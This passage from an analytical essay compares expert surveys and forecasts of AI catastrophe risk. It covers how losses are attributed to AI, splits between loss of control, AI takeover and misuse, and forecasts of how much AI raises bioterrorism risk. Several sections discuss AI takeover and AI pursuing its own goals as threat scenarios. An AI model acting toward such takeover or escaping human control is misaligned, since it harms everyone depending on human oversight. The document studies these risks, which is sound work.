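The survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios reported, asks about weapons directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

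They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as before and add no new safeguards against AI risk. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The two figures of 12% in the Axios article, for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, come from the second scenario. The table shows the mean chance of catastrophe for these two risks and three others.

| AI risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
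|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Participants rated only the risks they knew about. Among the 272 participants, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Each figure therefore comes from a partly different group of people, as with the tournament's specialists, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subject.

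A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy would each count as a catastrophe. Some of the experts' comments mention a threshold of $20 billion a year, which looks like the $100 billion spread over five years. One expert believed that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year. If both are right, a few years of ordinary cybercrime would amount to a catastrophe, and a good part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could reflect financial losses rather than deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's forecasts for 2030, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, ranged from only 0.01% to 0.35%.

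### Whether the 24 risks overlap

Saeri and colleagues write in a supplement that they designed their categories to be mutually exclusive, because the experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. But in a footnote to the main text, they concede that the top two categories overlap, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both".

According to the footnote, harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm that could come about through misuse, an accident or an AI's own goals belongs under dangerous capabilities. This rule might have separated the two categories, but the definitions that the experts saw do not include it. The definition of dangerous capabilities mentions weapons development and names "malicious human actors" as a possible cause of harm, so an expert who followed it would include the terrorists'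 virus. An expert rating weapons would also include it, because that definition covers biological weapons. If an AI released the virus for reasons of its own, the attack would fit both dangerous capabilities and the category for AI pursuing its own goals.

The published comments suggest that the experts sorted similar events under different risks. One used a hypothetical AI that creates a deadly virus during laboratory work as an example of AI pursuing its own goals, while others discussed biological threats under dangerous capabilities. Another expert put deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, even though the definition of weapons and cyberattacks includes lethal autonomous weapons. The comments on weapons and cyberattacks are mostly about cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues printed only a handful of comments for each risk, so this is weak evidence, but biological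 weapons may have added more to the figure for dangerous capabilities than to the one for weapons and cyberattacks.

The list also mixes hazards with the conditions that make them worse. Ord would call competitive dynamics and "governance failure" risk factors, because neither causes deaths by itself. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe and cited the secret development of autonomous weapons as an example, although those weapons have their own category. If two governments raced to deploy them without testing, and a million people died, the same deaths could count under weapons, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

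Nobody asked the experts for a total, and the separate figures allow a wide range of totals. Suppose both groups of experts would have agreed on the two highest risks in the scenario without new safeguards. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5% if every catastrophe from weapons also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, and 42.5% if the two could never both happen. With safeguards, the range is 12% to 24%, so adding the two figures in the Axios article gives the highest possible answer.

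The range for all 24 risks is wider still. Without new safeguards, 18 of them have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, which adds up to 210% or more. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 89\%.$$

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that some catastrophe is likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If they overlapped as much as possible, the probability of at least one would be 21.5%.

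### Harm that AI adds and harm that involves AI

The categories overlap, and the experts also seem to have disagreed about when to attribute harm to AI. One asked whether the survey meant absolute harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The expert on cyberattacks had counted the full cost of every attack that used AI. That is broader than the but-for test, since many of those attacks would have happened without AI.

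Suppose criminals who use AI cause $120 billion in losses over five years, and would have caused $90 billion without it. The full $120 billion would qualify as a catastrophe under the study's definition, but the $30 billion that AI added would fall well short.

The figure for environmental harm raises the same doubt. Even with safeguards, it is 12%, equal to the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The environmental threshold is devastation across a continent, and it is hard to see how data centres could cause that by 2030. Some respondents may have been thinking of financial losses, but others probably included damage from causes other than AI. One expert called environmental risk "already severe without AI", with AI adding a significant portion. The total for such a risk could be much larger than the part AI adds.

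### Why neither survey gives AI's share

Neither survey covers other causes of existential risk, so calculating AI's share of the total requires an estimate of the other risks from elsewhere. In Ord's table, the entries other than AI add up to 9%. The 655 answers to the 100-year question from AI Impacts had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Combined with Ord's 9%, the median would make AI's share 36%, and the mean would make it 62%.

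Borrowing can also count some risks twice. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics appears to include attacks by terrorists who get help from AI, and a researcher asked about "future AI advances" could reasonably count those attacks too. If both figures included all 3.3 points, removing them from Ord's side would raise AI's share to 47% with the median and 72% with the mean.

The MIT and Queensland study can't provide even AI's part of an estimate of total existential risk. Its highest level of harm includes both a $100 billion loss and an existential threat to humanity, and the experts did not give separate probabilities for the two.

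## Estimates that divide AI risk by route

The AI Impacts survey could not separate loss of control from AI's other routes to catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* avoids that problem by dividing a total risk estimate by route. The essay, entered in a 2023 contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one through other routes.

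| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI-related catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Counting only loss of control leaves out 51% of the existential risk in this table and 65% of the risk of any catastrophe.

The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot keep an AI's actions within acceptable limits, redirect it or stop it. Its other category covers cases in which people control the system and do harm with it, for instance by making a pathogen, building up their nuclear arsenals or setting up a permanent dictatorship. This category also includes "value erosion", in which competition gradually takes away humanity's ability to steer its future. Many people would call that a slow loss of control, and counting it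 as such would raise the 5.7%.

A catastrophe that fits both columns goes under loss of control. In the essay's example, a power-seeking AI damages public debate until a full-scale nuclear war breaks out, and the whole war counts as loss of control. This is close to counting by actor, although the essay doesn't discuss what would have happened without AI.

### Where the 6% comes from

The 26% in the bottom row comes mostly from Metaculus. In May 2023 its users gave a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible for it, which implies about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing this by 65%, the paper's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, gives 26%.

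That division assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070. A pandemic that terrorists start in 2030 with a system weaker than AGI would violate this assumption. The Metaculus question also doesn't match the essay's list of routes. The question requires the death of at least 10% of humanity, so the 26% excludes dictatorships that kill fewer people, yet the essay includes such dictatorships among the other routes.

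The bigger difficulty is that Metaculus counts only catastrophes that result "principally" from AI, so forecasters may have excluded those in which terrorists or generals use it. If they did, the 26% is already nearly all loss of control, and the risk from misuse should be added to it. The paper instead subtracts misuse from the 26%, which would make both columns too small.

The paper divides the total using a tree of scenarios built from four uncertainties: how intense the competition to build AI is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several come to dominate, and whether those systems are aligned, meaning that they try to do what their operators want. This gives 16 combinations. For example, the chance of intense competition, fast progress, a single dominant system and misalignment is 60% × 50% × 60% × 70%, or 12.6%. All of these probabilities assume that a catastrophe happens.

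For each combination, the authors then judged how often loss of control would be responsible. Their answers run from 1%, in a world where a single aligned AI arrives slowly under mild competition, to 70%. The weighted average is 35%, which leaves 65% for the other routes. Finally, they judged how often each kind of catastrophe would be permanent. The averages are 63% for loss of control and 35% for the other routes. The other routes are therefore nearly twice as common but a little over half as likely to be permanent, so the two existential risks are almost equal.

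The 35% looks high for wars and pandemics. Ord gave full-scale nuclear war a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential, and Metaculus users gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance of killing 95% of people. The essay's lowest value for any scenario without loss of control is 20%. According to the essay, AGI could design several pathogens at once, aimed at crops as well as people, and a civilisation that lost 95% of its population could not rebuild because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone. If only 5% of these catastrophes were permanent, the other routes would add 0.8 percentage points of existential risk instead of 6.0, and counting loss of control alone would omit 13% of the total. But a permanent dictatorship is permanent by definition, so the right average depends on how the 16.9 points divide between dictatorships and plagues.

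The essay does not estimate how much risk AI adds through any one hazard. It cites an estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that a severe nuclear winter follows. It predicts that AGI will raise these numbers "considerably" but does not give a figure for the increase, and it has no separate estimate for pandemics. The 6.0% is what remains after loss of control is excluded, so it does not show AI's contribution through each hazard.

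Updating the Metaculus figures would make little difference to the split. The October 2025 answers (35% and 27%) lower the chance of any AGI catastrophe from 26% to about 15%, but both columns shrink by the same factor. The split comes entirely from the authors' own judgement. They used single numbers without ranges, and when a commenter pointed out that they had ignored cyberattacks, one author agreed and added that they should have talked to some researchers.

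### Christiano's overlapping outcomes

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, gave a more detailed breakdown in April 2023. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, by which he meant systems that make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up" its future within those ten years.

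These figures add up to 88%, but they overlap heavily. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the smaller numbers behind them, which can be used to build non-overlapping categories.

| Outcome | Takeover? | Most people die within ten years? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | Yes | No | 11% |
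| War, terrorism or something similar kills most people | No | Yes | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | No | No | 15% |
| **Irreversible failure** | | | **46%** |

The top two rows make up the 22% for takeover, and the rows with mass death make up the 20%. Takeover is 48% of the whole, so counting it alone would omit 52%, almost exactly the proportion that the essay's figures give for loss of control. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because most of what Christiano adds to takeover is a different kind of risk. His examples for the 15% are "driving ourselves crazy", permanent dystopia and unwise commitments. War, terrorism and similar disasters, the part closest to AI's indirect contribution through other hazards, account for 9 of the 46 points, or 20% of the total.

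Christiano attributes these disasters to AI partly because of when they happen. The 9% covers deaths that are "a direct consequence of building AI" and also deaths during the rapid change that follows. A nuclear war over an old border dispute, five years after powerful AI arrives, could count even if it would have happened without AI. But a pandemic that terrorists start with a much weaker AI, long before human labour becomes obsolete, seems to come too early to count. One reader asked what to call the 46%, since by Christiano's own account most of it isn't "from AI".

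He also treats all 9 points as irreversible, although "most humans" meant only more than half. In reply to a question, he said he had assumed the chance of mass death without a takeover was close to the chance of extinction. If only a third of such disasters were irreversible, as the essay's average suggests, the total would fall from 46% to 40% and takeover's share would rise to 55%. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* makes a similar point about dystopia. An immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and then give way to something much better, which would be terrible but would not belong in the 46%.

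Another researcher, whose numbers were otherwise close to Christiano's, was more doubtful about existential risk without a takeover because he thought the world was very robust. This disagreement affects takeover's share of the risk more than any of the definitions do, since that share would be 100% if nothing short of a takeover could do permanent damage.

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", so they are less precise than a table that adds up neatly can suggest. He said that only the 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job. The other 7 percentage points of takeover risk come from smarter systems that those systems build.

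Few public estimates are this detailed. In the September 2026 debate about AI and extinction, people who gave a percentage seldom said which routes it included. Someone with Christiano's beliefs could truthfully quote 15% for takeover by human-built AI, 22% for any takeover, 20% for mass death, 31% for takeover or mass death, or 46% for irreversible failure. Two people who quote 15% and 46% may therefore have the same beliefs about AI risk.

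### A study of skeptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament with a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the skeptics' median estimate of this risk was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

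Both figures already include misuse. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. In a note on a question about smaller disasters, Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same test and count a disaster as caused by AI if a terrorist uses AI to build a much more dangerous bioweapon than he could otherwise have had. They exclude drone attacks in Ukraine, because similar violence could have happened without AI.

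The 80% threshold is strict. If 70% of the panel thought AI was necessary for a plague, the plague would not count at all. But one skeptic, called Blake in the study, still thought the rule would cover nearly everything. On a separate question about AI killing at least 60% of humanity within five years, Blake counted both an AI-made virus and a nuclear war that started because AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake found it hard to imagine anything short of an asteroid strike killing that many people this century without AI playing a major part. Blake still gave the question only a 1.5% probability, which shows that a forecaster can attribute almost all of a risk to AI and consider the risk small.

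The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a collapse in well-being, defined as people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. (Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored 5.7.) The skeptics gave these outcomes a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave them 40%.

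| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any outcome in the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any outcome in the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 30% partly because more outcomes are counted and partly because the time limit is extended. In the middle row, which keeps the 2100 limit, the wider outcomes multiply the skeptics' figure by 63. The extra nine centuries then multiply it by four. For the concerned group, most of the increase also comes from the wider outcomes, because they expect the danger to arrive this century. The skeptics' 30% is only approximate. It comes from a 70% chance that none of the outcomes happens, but their answers for separate periods add up to 39.6% over the thousand years.

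Even the step from 0.12% to 7.6% partly reflects changes in which outcomes and which kinds of AI are counted. The wider set includes a miserable world with billions of people in it, which is a different event from extinction however causes are attributed. It also counts only harm from AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, while the original question covers any AI developed after 2022. A pandemic made with a chatbot in 2030 could therefore count towards the 0.12% but not the 7.6%.

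### How much of the risk is misuse

An appendix to the study is more useful for dividing AI risk, because it reports participants' answers about outcomes the institute designed to be mutually exclusive. These are the medians for the six bad outcomes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
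| AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from deliberate misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being that nobody directed | 2.5% | 1% |
| **Sum** | **7.6%** | **23.5%** |

Misuse makes up about half of the skeptics' estimate of extinction risk from AI and 3% of the concerned group's. The groups differ most on extinction that an AI causes intentionally, where the concerned group's median estimate is 800 times the skeptics' before rounding. For extinction through misuse, it is about 18 times as high. The skeptics are more worried than the concerned group that people will use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state.

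Across all six outcomes, deliberate misuse accounts for at least 53% of the skeptics' total and at least 11% of the concerned group's. These shares could be as high as 67% and 32%, because the fourth outcome includes both people who use AI to kill and AI that kills on its own. The shares are also rough because the totals are sums of medians, which can be a poor guide to a group's overall estimate. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, but the group gave 35% when asked about the six outcomes together.

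Each group had 11 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the averages are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The difference between the groups is more informative. People who think a takeover is unlikely give lower estimates of total AI risk and attribute a larger share of it to human misuse. Leaving out misuse would hardly change the concerned group's estimate of extinction risk but would halve the skeptics' estimate.

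The study also covers influence in the other direction, from war to AI. The concerned participants gave an 11.5% chance that at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would be formally at war for a year or more by 2030. Their median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was 25% early in the project, and it would rise to 40% if such a war happened. One person with those beliefs would have to put the probability without such a war at about 23%. About 2 of the 25 percentage points of AI risk therefore depend on war, if war causes the increase and is not just a sign of a more dangerous world. A table that assigned indirect contributions consistently would have to consider moving risk out of the AI row as well as into it.

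### Whether biology could be half of AI risk

None of these breakdowns has a separate entry for pandemics. The forum post that called for measuring the overlap between AI and biological risk also includes a rough estimate. The Metaculus shares add up to 132%, and the post's author treated the extra 32 points as overlap. The author guessed that about half of biotechnology's 27% would also count as AI, and rounded this to 15 points, which would make AI-enabled biology almost half of AI's 34%. The author found this suspiciously high, and noticed that if AI were also involved in all the rest of the overlap, almost none of its 34% would come from AI alone. The calculation is weak evidence for any particular share, because inconsistent answers and repeat catastrophes can explain much of the 132%.

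David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in the comments that biology's share must be well below half. Before AI reaches human level, he said, it could help skilled groups make bioweapons, but there are few such groups, they face many safeguards, and the same tools speed up defences. He thought it very implausible that these groups would find anything ten times worse than natural diseases. Once AI reaches human level, he argued, people or the AI itself could build vast numbers of fast-thinking systems, which would be extremely dangerous in so many ways that blocking the biological route would hardly help. He thought blocking it would help even less against a hostile superintelligence.

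A reader asked what other attack could work better than releasing bioweapons and then hunting down the survivors. The reader argued that if only an enormously scaled-up superintelligence could carry out such an attack, and that kind of system turned out to be impossible, AI could not cause extinction in the near future. Manheim replied that he did not know how large a system would have to be, but that one with practically unlimited resources would have many options. He also denied that biological misuse posed any existential risk in the near term, arguing that making a bioweapon is harder than people assume and that AI would not help much with the hardest steps. He did not estimate how much AI adds to the chance of a lesser pandemic, which later forecasts have tried to measure.

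Part of this dispute is about which takeovers to count as biological. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly use a virus, but would use something else if viruses did not exist. Every such takeover is biological when counted by weapon, but none is under the but-for test, because removing biology would save nobody. Manheim's argument that the method makes no difference works only under the but-for test, while the reader's question about the best weapon matters mainly when counting by weapon.

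If AI takeovers are not counted under biology, each breakdown gives an upper limit on biology's share. That limit is what the share would be if every catastrophe that AI-assisted people could cause with a pathogen were a pandemic.

| Source and outcome | Highest possible share for AI-enabled biology |
|---|---|
| Essay, existential catastrophe | 51% |
| Christiano, death of most people | 45% |
| Christiano, irreversible failure | 20% |
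| Skeptics, extinction | About 50% |
| Concerned group, extinction | 3% |

Several of these ceilings also include wars and dictatorships, so biology's real shares should be lower, and Manheim's conclusion looks right for existential risk. It is less certain for global catastrophe, the outcome that the Metaculus shares are based on. The essay's ceiling for that outcome is 65%, and biology would reach half of the total if about three-quarters of the catastrophes without loss of control were pandemics. Manheim's doubt about pathogens far worse than natural ones matters less for global catastrophe, because a disease no deadlier than the Black Death could kill more than 10% of humanity.

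## Forecasts of how much AI adds to biological risk

Manheim thought that AI would not help much with the hardest steps of making a bioweapon, but he did not quantify the effect. In two studies from 2025, forecasters estimated the chance of an epidemic as things stand, then estimated it again assuming AI had gained a particular skill. The difference between the two estimates is the forecasters' guess at AI's indirect contribution.

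### The 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Earlier forecasts covered far larger disasters. The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 8,000 times higher.

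The institute described 13 hypothetical results of tests on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asked participants how each would change the forecast. In one, an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Participants also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, both with and without safeguards. With the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and block attempts to bypass the models' refusals, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

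| Assumption | Median expert's chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is paired with the 1.25% and does not continue the sequence from 0.3% to 1.5%. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about AI's skills.

### The attributable fraction

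Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to estimate how much of a disease would disappear without one of its causes, such as how many smokers' lung cancers are due to smoking. For an epidemic $E$ and an AI capability $C$, it is

$$AF = \frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \text{not } C)}{P(E \mid C)}.$$

If the risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it, the fraction of the risk attributable to the capability is (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%. If AI had this capability, four in five such epidemics would not happen without it. This is the but-for test expressed as a percentage, and it works even if nobody can identify which epidemics depended on AI.

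The 80% assumes that the capability causes the whole increase. But the experts said how likely an epidemic would be if AI passed the test, and their answers could include added risk that the capability doesn't cause. For example, if AI beat virologists years ahead of schedule, a forecaster might conclude that AI and biotechnology were both moving faster than expected, and raise the forecast for that reason too. If half of the 1.2-point increase came from such inferences, the attributable fraction would be 40%.

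Later events allow a rough check of the conditional forecast. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Anyone who took the forecast literally should then have raised their estimate to 1.5%. But the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader outcome, which also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that their median estimate was 0.3%. The two panels were different, some forecasters may not have heard about o3, and AI companies had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, the condition seems to have been met without the fivefold increase in estimated risk that the forecast implied.

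The baseline also averages over futures with and without the skill, like the tournament's forecasts that assumed nothing about AGI, so it isn't a forecast for a world without AI. An expert who gave the skill a 10% chance would have to put the risk without it at 0.17%. The attributable fraction would then be 89% in a world with the skill, but across all futures the skill would account for only 0.13 of the 0.3 percentage points, or 44%. The 44% is the right figure for a table of total risk, because such a table has to allow for the chance that AI never gains the skill.

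The effect of the safeguards is harder to interpret, because checks on DNA orders would also stop some plotters who had never used AI. The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza scenario adds, which lowers the attributable fraction from 76% to 25% if the risk without AI stays at 0.3%. If the checks lowered that risk to 0.2%, AI would still be responsible for half of the remaining 0.4%.

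### Why involvement is a weak test

Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who oversaw biological defence programmes, was once asked how likely it was that AI would be "somehow involved" in a human-caused biological catastrophe that kills more than 1% of humanity within 15 years. He gave no number, but said he would "not be at all surprised" if such a catastrophe were "AI-enabled", which implies a larger role for AI than "somehow involved". He said terrorist groups had wanted biological weapons for thirty years, but the authorities had stopped them or they had lacked the ability, and AI would widen access to that ability.

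AI can be involved in a plot without adding to the risk. If nine out of ten plotters use a chatbot in 2028, as they might use a search engine, AI is involved in nine out of ten plots, but the attributable fraction is zero if the chatbot makes no difference to any of them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. AI was involved in all five, but the requests alone do not show that it made an attack more likely.

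### From a test result to expected deaths

The researcher Luca Righetti starts with a test result and works forward to deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers only lone individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities:

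$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

- $A$ is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money.
- $L$ is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- $O$ is the share of those who would also succeed outside a controlled setting, where they have to avoid detection.
- $R$ is the share who would try in a given year.
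- $E$ is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which he puts at 20%.
- $D$ is the average number of deaths if it does, which he puts at 2.5 million.

Righetti draws on two tests to estimate AI's effect. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a virus-making exercise by 10 percentage points. In the second, judges score attack plans that graduates write with AI's help at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet in an earlier study. Righetti adds the trial's 10 points directly to $L$, raising it from 1% to 11%, and sets the other changes by judgement.

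| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $L$, before and after | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| $O$ | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$ per million, before and after | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's table labels $O$ as the share who would be caught, but his results follow only if it is the share who succeed. He leaves $O$ unchanged because the lower ability of the people AI has newly taught roughly offsets its help with planning. He doubles $R$ for non-specialists because people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work.

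In Righetti's model, about 20,000 PhDs could carry out an attack before AI. If each has a 0.3 in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the annual chance of an attack is 0.6%. The other two groups bring this to 0.8%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.16% before AI. With AI, it rises to 1.14%. Righetti also ran 100,000 simulations over a range of values for each quantity and got medians of 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he puts the cost of the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

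AI also changes who the risk comes from. The share from PhDs falls from about three-quarters before AI to a fifth afterwards, while science graduates come to account for 60%. Most of AI's contribution in this model therefore depends on whether it can teach laboratory work to people who have never done it.

It also depends on two changes happening together. If AI made people more able but no more willing, the plain multiplication would give 0.69%, an increase of 0.53 percentage points. If it made them more willing but no more able, the increase would be 0.04 points. With both changes, the increase is 0.97 points. The remaining 0.4 points are an interaction term, the extra risk that exists only when both changes occur. Righetti assumes that AI causes both, so all 0.4 points count as AI's contribution. If a new ideology made people more willing instead, the 0.4 points would depend on the ideology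 as much as on AI.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. In the table, "discovery" means that AI or another technology also helps identify viruses that could cause a new pandemic. Righetti then raises $E$ to 30% and $D$ to 10 million.

| Estimate | Chance of an epidemic per year | AI's share | Expected deaths per year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
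| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 86% | 2,000 → 14,000 | 86% |
| Righetti, with discovery | 0.15% → 1.3% | 88% | 2,000 → 52,000 | 96% |
| Six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 67% | 5,000 → 7,000 | 29% |
| Six experts, with discovery | 0.2% → 0.8% | 75% | 5,000 → 68,000 | 93% |

In the third row, the risk triples but deaths rise by only 40%. The experts may have expected most of AI's extra epidemics to be small, but more likely the medians come from different people.

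All of these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. AI's share of the risk may be less uncertain than the risk, because any factor that multiplies both figures equally cancels out. If only 2% of attacks became epidemics, both annual figures would be ten times lower, but AI's share would still be 86%.

However, the similarity between Righetti's 86% and the survey's 80% is not strong confirmation, because he chose some of his inputs using answers from the same 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. His reviewers had also read his reasoning before they gave their own estimates.

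### The laboratory trial of 2026

Righetti's model needs a trial of how much AI helps people in a real laboratory, and the nonprofit Active Site published one in February 2026. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) counts the trial among the most rigorous attempts so far to test AI's biological risk. The 153 participants, undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work on a series of tasks related to reconstructing a virus. About half could use both the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet.

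Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of participants with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or about four people compared with five. The results show no sign of a large benefit, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. In another randomised trial published that month, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tests as those without it, but those tests were done entirely on computers.

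Forecasters had expected AI to help in the laboratory. Their median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would predict if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. The median forecast would be 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The forecasters gave 0.3% for a repeat in which only 5% succeeded, so the attributable fractions are 57% and 77%. The 57% seems a better guide than the survey's 80%, because random assignment would show that AI caused the gain in skill,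 though the link from skill to outbreaks is still a guess.

These forecasters expected a more modest result, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. It is unclear how much weight these forecasts deserve, because forecasters in this field expected AI to do well on the virology test years later than it did and overestimated how much AI would help with lab work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved problem and notes that groups of experts differ so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

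### From epidemics to extinction

An attributable fraction of 80% for epidemics need not hold for existential catastrophes. Of the survey's 1.5%, 0.3 points would be there anyway and AI adds 1.2. Let $s_0$ be the chance that one of the first kind becomes an existential catastrophe, and $s_{AI}$ the chance for one that AI adds. AI's share of the existential risk is then

$$\frac{1.2\,s_{AI}}{1.2\,s_{AI} + 0.3\,s_0}.$$

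| Chance that an epidemic AI adds becomes existential, compared with the others | AI's share of existential risk |
|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 4% |
| One-tenth | 29% |
| The same | 80% |
| Ten times | 98% |

An AI that coaches beginners probably belongs near the top of this table. It might teach a beginner to copy a known virus, but no known virus has come close to ending humanity. State laboratories and skilled groups could do much worse, but they need the coaching least, so more of their attacks are in the 0.3 points. An AI that invents new pathogens belongs near the bottom. Righetti's estimates move in that direction when he adds discovery, with AI's share becoming larger for deaths than for epidemics.

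Forecasters disagree about how rarely a pandemic would cause extinction. In the tournament figures that Williams reports, superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, while biological experts thought it was three times as likely. The ratio must be larger still when the threshold is 100,000 deaths instead of a tenth of humanity.

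Ord's estimate shows how different the two kinds of event are. At 0.3% a year, a century would bring 0.3 human-caused epidemics on average, so about one in nine of them would have to end humanity's potential to produce his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. That is hard to believe of epidemics that may kill no more people than seasonal flu does in a year. Either the annual risk will rise a great deal or, more plausibly, Ord's figure depends on a small number of much worse pathogens. The survey's 80% is almost no evidence about AI's part in those.

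### Whether AI will raise the risk before lowering it

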